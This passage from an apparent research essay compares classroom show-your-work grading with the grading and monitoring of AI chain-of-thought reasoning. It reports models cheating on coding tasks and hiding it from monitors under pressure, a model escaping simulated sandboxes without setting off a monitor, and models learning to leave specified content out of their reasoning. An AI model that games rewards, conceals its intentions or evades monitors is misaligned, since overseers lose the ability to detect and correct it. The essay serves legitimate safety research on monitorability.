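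Markers can also watch what a model does, but its actions alone seem to be weaker evidence. In *CoT Monitoring* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o look for cheating by a more capable model on coding tasks. With the chain of thought, it did much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs.

Newer models have made it harder to monitor actions alone, so developers can't simply stop reading the text models write. The UK AI Security Institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all rounds, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. The institute tested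 a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

### Whether the reward depends on the text

Show-your-work grading makes the second premise true by design. The premise is false when training rewards only the outcome, though in practice training can still put pressure on the text indirectly.

The best-known route is spillover, in which rewards for the answer also change the reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls spillover parametric when it happens because answers and reasoning share weights, and conditional when it happens because the same content tends to appear in both. Either way, a developer who penalises answers that mention cheating may get a model that cheats without mentioning it in its answer or its reasoning. Golechha and colleagues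 found that the penalty for drifting from the original model's wording may be another route, though they compared only two runs.

Korbak and colleagues also raise the possibility of selection across training runs. A developer might train a coding model, read its reasoning for signs of cheating, repair the tasks on which it cheated, and train again. Each round removes the opportunities for cheating that the model wrote about and leaves those it exploited without comment. After several rounds, most of the remaining cheating goes unmentioned in the model's reasoning. This happens even if nobody scores the reasoning, because the developer uses it to decide which tasks to repair.

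Teachers may do something similar when they rewrite a lesson because of mistakes they find in exercise books. Misunderstandings that students leave out of their written work don't lead to a better lesson.

Even if a developer blocks all these routes, the chain of thought may be a poor record of the model's reasoning, as it was in Yan and Hewitt's experiment. The four premises describe only one cause of performative reasoning.

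### Whether the learner moves towards the reward

Henderson and colleagues think most students will work for the grade even when they believe another approach would teach them more. But a student has to notice what earns marks and then decide to act on it. In Liljedahl and Allan's interviews, a quarter of the students in the marked classes hadn't done their homework, so marks don't control everyone.

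A model makes no comparable decision during training, because the software adjusts its weights directly. The third premise is therefore more reliable for models in one respect, because training can add up incentives that no student would notice.

Training may change a model's chain of thought through penalties too small for a student to notice, such as a ten-thousandth of a mark for an honest sentence. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accidental grading gives a rough rule for how such small effects add up. If the chain of thought typically affects the reward by one ten-thousandth as much as the reward varies overall, training on 10 million attempts should change the chain of thought about as much as training on 1,000 attempts in which only the chain of thought affected the reward. The rule assumes a simple form of reinforcement learning that makes small adjustments, and the reviewer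 knows of no strong evidence against it.

However, reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. If all 16 attempts at a question contain the same flattering phrase, the phrase can't explain any difference in their scores, so training doesn't favour it. How quickly models adapt to grading also varies a great deal between experiments. Small models learned to exploit six of eight weaknesses that researchers planted in a marker, but when OpenAI deliberately graded chains of thought, the properties it examined stayed largely unchanged. The premise holds as a tendency, but developers can't use it to work out how much grading is too much.

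Models may also be becoming more like students in their ability to choose what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI was reassured to find that leading reasoning models could rarely control their chains of thought when told to, with scores ranging from 0.1% to 15.4%. In April, METR (2026) fine-tuned open models on one set of instructions about their reasoning, such as ending it with a given phrase, and tested them on another. The models became meaningfully better at following such instructions. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control.

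The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技. The recent models still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In these tests the models were told what to leave out, and the institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

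This ability would matter even if developers never graded a chain of thought. A student who knows that Instructor 5 rewards short answers can write one for that instructor and a full explanation for someone else. A model with enough control over its text could likewise recognise a monitor and write for it, even if it had never been trained against that monitor.

### Whether convincing text costs less than understanding

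The fourth premise is usually true in schools. Owen can copy a derivation more easily than he can learn algebra, and a student can fill in the line labelled "Principle used" without knowing how to apply the principle. The premise is often true for models too, but it fails when a model can't do the task without the working.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this with a puzzle in which every correct step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model follows a series of swaps, writing down the contents of all the boxes after each swap. Xin replaced one line of the working with a wrong arrangement and let the model continue. The table shows a short example of what would follow.

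| | Original working | Working with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | C A B D |
| Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B A D C | C A D B |

A model that works from the line it has just read should finish with C A D B, while one that tracks the letters internally and writes the lines for show should return to B A D C. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model followed the planted error 16–18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did so 97–100% of the time. Across all the models, at most 6% of continuations returned to the correct arrangement.

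The small models scored low partly because they struggled with the puzzle, since a model that can't track the letters can't follow an altered line either. But even on problems where the smallest Qwen3 models had written correct lines before the change, they followed the altered line about 40% of the time, far less often than the large models.

Without written steps, no model did better than chance (about 4%, given 24 possible arrangements) on puzzles with four or more swaps. So the large models needed the written steps and used them. They also worked out each line from the one before it instead of copying the three worked examples in the prompt, which is a test that a student who mimics would fail.

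A careful student might have noticed that the planted line was wrong and corrected it. So although the result suggests that the text affects the model's answer, it also raises doubt about whether the model checks its work.

Xin tested fairly small models on one artificial puzzle, and current models can do far more without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can solve 40-minute competition problems with no visible working, so this exception now covers fewer tasks. It also covers only reasoning that the model has to write down. An agent may need to write out a long calculation to move money between accounts, but it can do so without writing down its reason for the transfer.

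The premise also fails when a checker is complete, meaning it accepts only work with the property we want. A formal proof checker does this for proofs, but it doesn't check the chain of thought that led to them.

### A reward that stock phrases can't earn

A developer might also look for a reward that depends on the text but is hard to earn with empty text. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a chain of thought for carrying information about the output that follows it, without judging whether the reasoning looks correct, honest or harmless.

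The training software takes several attempts at the same question and calculates how probable each output is after its own chain of thought and after the others. The reward is

(1 / length of the output) × log(probability after its own chain of thought / average probability after all the chains of thought for that question).

Suppose a model makes four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average probability is 0.35, and the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.35 is about 0.83. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four, the logarithm would be zero. A paragraph of general remarks about being careful would earn no reward, because it would fit any output equally well.

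A model could invent a code, for instance by writing "wait" only when it was about to cheat. The training therefore penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, so that words keep roughly their old meaning.

The researchers tried this on a small coding model that they had trained to cheat and hide it. Before the new training, a monitor reading the model's chain of thought caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterward it caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty for changing what a chain of thought leads to, the monitor caught 54.5% but also flagged 20.1% of honest attempts as cheating.

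In these experiments, rewarding text made it more informative. The risk of performative reasoning remains, because a chain of thought like Marta's, with tidy algebra ending in 8, predicts the answer as well as Hanne's. But Anwar and colleagues report that the training also made models' answers depend more on their reasoning, so the benefit seems to go beyond stating the answer early.

Teachers could similarly ask whether a colleague could use a student's written work to predict how the student would answer the next problem. None of the education studies tried grading on that basis.

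### Which findings carry over

| Finding about students | Does it carry over to models? | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Markers give credit for resemblance | Yes | AI experiments |
| Penalties for candour encourage silence | Yes, under strong pressure | AI experiments |
| Completion marks lead to faked work | Probably | Analogy and one related experiment |
| Familiar problems exaggerate understanding | Yes | AI experiments |
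| Self-explanation improves learning | No | Different mechanism |
| Effort and boredom shape the working | No | Developers set the costs |
| Students forget over a week | No | The weights stay fixed |
| Sizes of effects | No | They vary even between models |
| Imitation can be a stage towards understanding | Undecided | Mixed evidence |

The best-supported parallel between students and AI is that both can earn credit for work that only resembles a good answer. Engineering students wrote out memorised solutions that looked relevant, and a model trained with a weak AI marker earned more and more credit that stronger models rejected. The markers may go wrong for different reasons, since a physics assistant can fill in gaps from experience, whereas an AI marker may match a phrase to the wrong criterion. In both cases, the learner gets credit for something missing from the work. Developers can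 quickly replace the marker with a better one, which physics departments cannot do.

The evidence on penalties for candour is, unusually, stronger for models than for students. Henderson and colleagues studied how instructors mark, but not whether the marking taught students to keep quiet. AI researchers have tested that effect in models. Under strong pressure on the chain of thought, the OpenAI model in Baker and colleagues' study hid its intentions and kept cheating. Anwar and colleagues got the same result in a small coding model, but they chose a version that concealed its cheating well, so their result shows that this can happen, not how often.

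Silence works in both cases because the burden of proof is on the instructor or the monitor. A monitor that flags only written evidence of cheating will pass a model that writes nothing incriminating, much like an instructor who deducts marks only for visible errors. Developers could shift the burden to the model by treating unexplained actions as suspicious. By analogy with students, this would work only if good explanations were hard to fake, which none of these experiments tested.

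The only evidence we have on weak pressure is OpenAI's accident, which had no measurable effect on monitorability but might have removed rare admissions. We can't use the classroom research to settle whether weak pressure removes them, because a student would need to notice the penalty before responding to it.

There is less evidence that the finding about completion marks carries over to AI. Students who got marks for having something on the page sometimes showed the teacher an old page or copied a friend's. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero a similar mark for putting its reasoning between the right tags, regardless of what the reasoning contained. But the model also earned marks for right answers, so we can't tell what effect the mark for tags would have had alone.

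Anwar and colleagues come closer by rewarding their cheating model for every token of reasoning. Its chains of thought became about as long as those trained to be informative, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating, compared with 37.4% for the informative ones. Rewarding length produced reasoning with little useful information in it. But the model was already hiding its cheating before this training, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding length makes an honest model start faking its reasoning.

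Both students and models need unfamiliar problems, and new numbers may not make a problem unfamiliar. *A New Assessment Model in Mechanics of Materials* (Averill, Roccabianca and Recktenwald, 2019) describes online homework that gave each student different values. Students shared spreadsheets that produced the answers once they typed in their own values. The instructors didn't return the final exams, so later classes presumably had no copies to memorise.

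Experiments with models support the same precaution. Models did much worse on familiar riddles when researchers removed the trick, and a maze-solving model failed on nearly all grids without walls. To test understanding, developers therefore need to change the idea a problem depends on and keep the new version out of the training data.

### Which findings do not carry over

Self-explanation helps students because they remember some of what they work out. Explaining an answer to a user doesn't change a model's weights, so the explanation may help the model in the rest of that conversation but not in future ones.

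Training on written working can change a model's weights, and it often helps, as it did with long arithmetic problems. Developers know this from experiments on models, so they didn't need to infer it from research on schoolchildren. The detailed findings also differ between children and models. Five-year-olds gained nothing from explaining their own answers, while models trained only on traces with wrong answers did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. These were very different tests, but a developer who followed the advice from the study of children would have thrown away useful training data.

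Effort and boredom explain a lot of what students do when asked to show their working. They put off homework, copy it to save time, or leave out steps that are tedious to write. A model has no free time to protect, and training doesn't discourage long working unless the developer makes length part of the score.

Developers sometimes train models to reason more briefly because long chains of thought are expensive to run. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 120B to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. Another model rated how completely and clearly each chain of thought set out the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4. On hard science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 rounds of training. The result resembles a hurried student's terse exam answer, but the developer knows exactly what caused it and can change that. Further training with a reward for informative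 reasoning recovered 56% of the drop in rating while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

Forgetting over time has no direct counterpart in AI models. Education researchers wait a week before testing students so that the students will have forgotten some of what they learned and will no longer have the worked example in front of them. A model with unchanged weights will perform as well next week as it does today. To find out whether the model depends on an example, a developer can delete the example from the prompt and test the model immediately. Further training may change the model's abilities, but this is comparable to teaching a student again rather than letting time pass.

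No effect size from a classroom should carry over to AI training. The 0.55 standard deviations for self-explanation and the 15 to 30 points at Michigan State come from particular students, lessons and exams. Numbers from one AI model often don't apply even to closely related models. The smallest and largest Qwen3 models in Xin's experiment behaved very differently, though they had trained on the same amount of text. A developer who wants to know how much a reward will distort a model's reasoning has to measure it on that model.

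### Whether imitation is a stage towards understanding

Education researchers haven't settled whether students who start by copying go on to reason for themselves. Some of Liljedahl and Allan's students copied from their notes and then solved questions that the notes didn't cover, but another student, Benny, kept false rules for years. The Umeå experiments suggest that students learn more when they have to find the method, but don't show that students who start by copying will keep doing so.

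The evidence from models is just as mixed. DeepMind's models made fewer reasoning errors when they had imitated human solutions before being rewarded for right answers, so imitation looks like a useful first stage. It may not be necessary, because R1-Zero learned to reason with no worked solutions to copy in that part of its training, although the underlying model had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics. The maze models trained on swapped logs learned to solve mazes, but the steps they wrote out did not show how they solved them.

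Developers are better placed than teachers to find out whether imitation is a stage in learning. They can save copies of a model throughout its training and give each copy the same transfer tasks, without the earlier tests affecting the later ones. If imitation is a stage, early copies should succeed only on problems like the examples, and later copies should begin to solve the transfer tasks without any change in the kind of training.

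Xin tried something close to this with eight saved copies of OLMo 2, an open family of models, to see when their answers began to depend on their written steps. None of the copies could track the boxes well enough for the test to work. The best, a finished model with 7 billion parameters, wrote correct lines up to the planted error only about 20% of the time.
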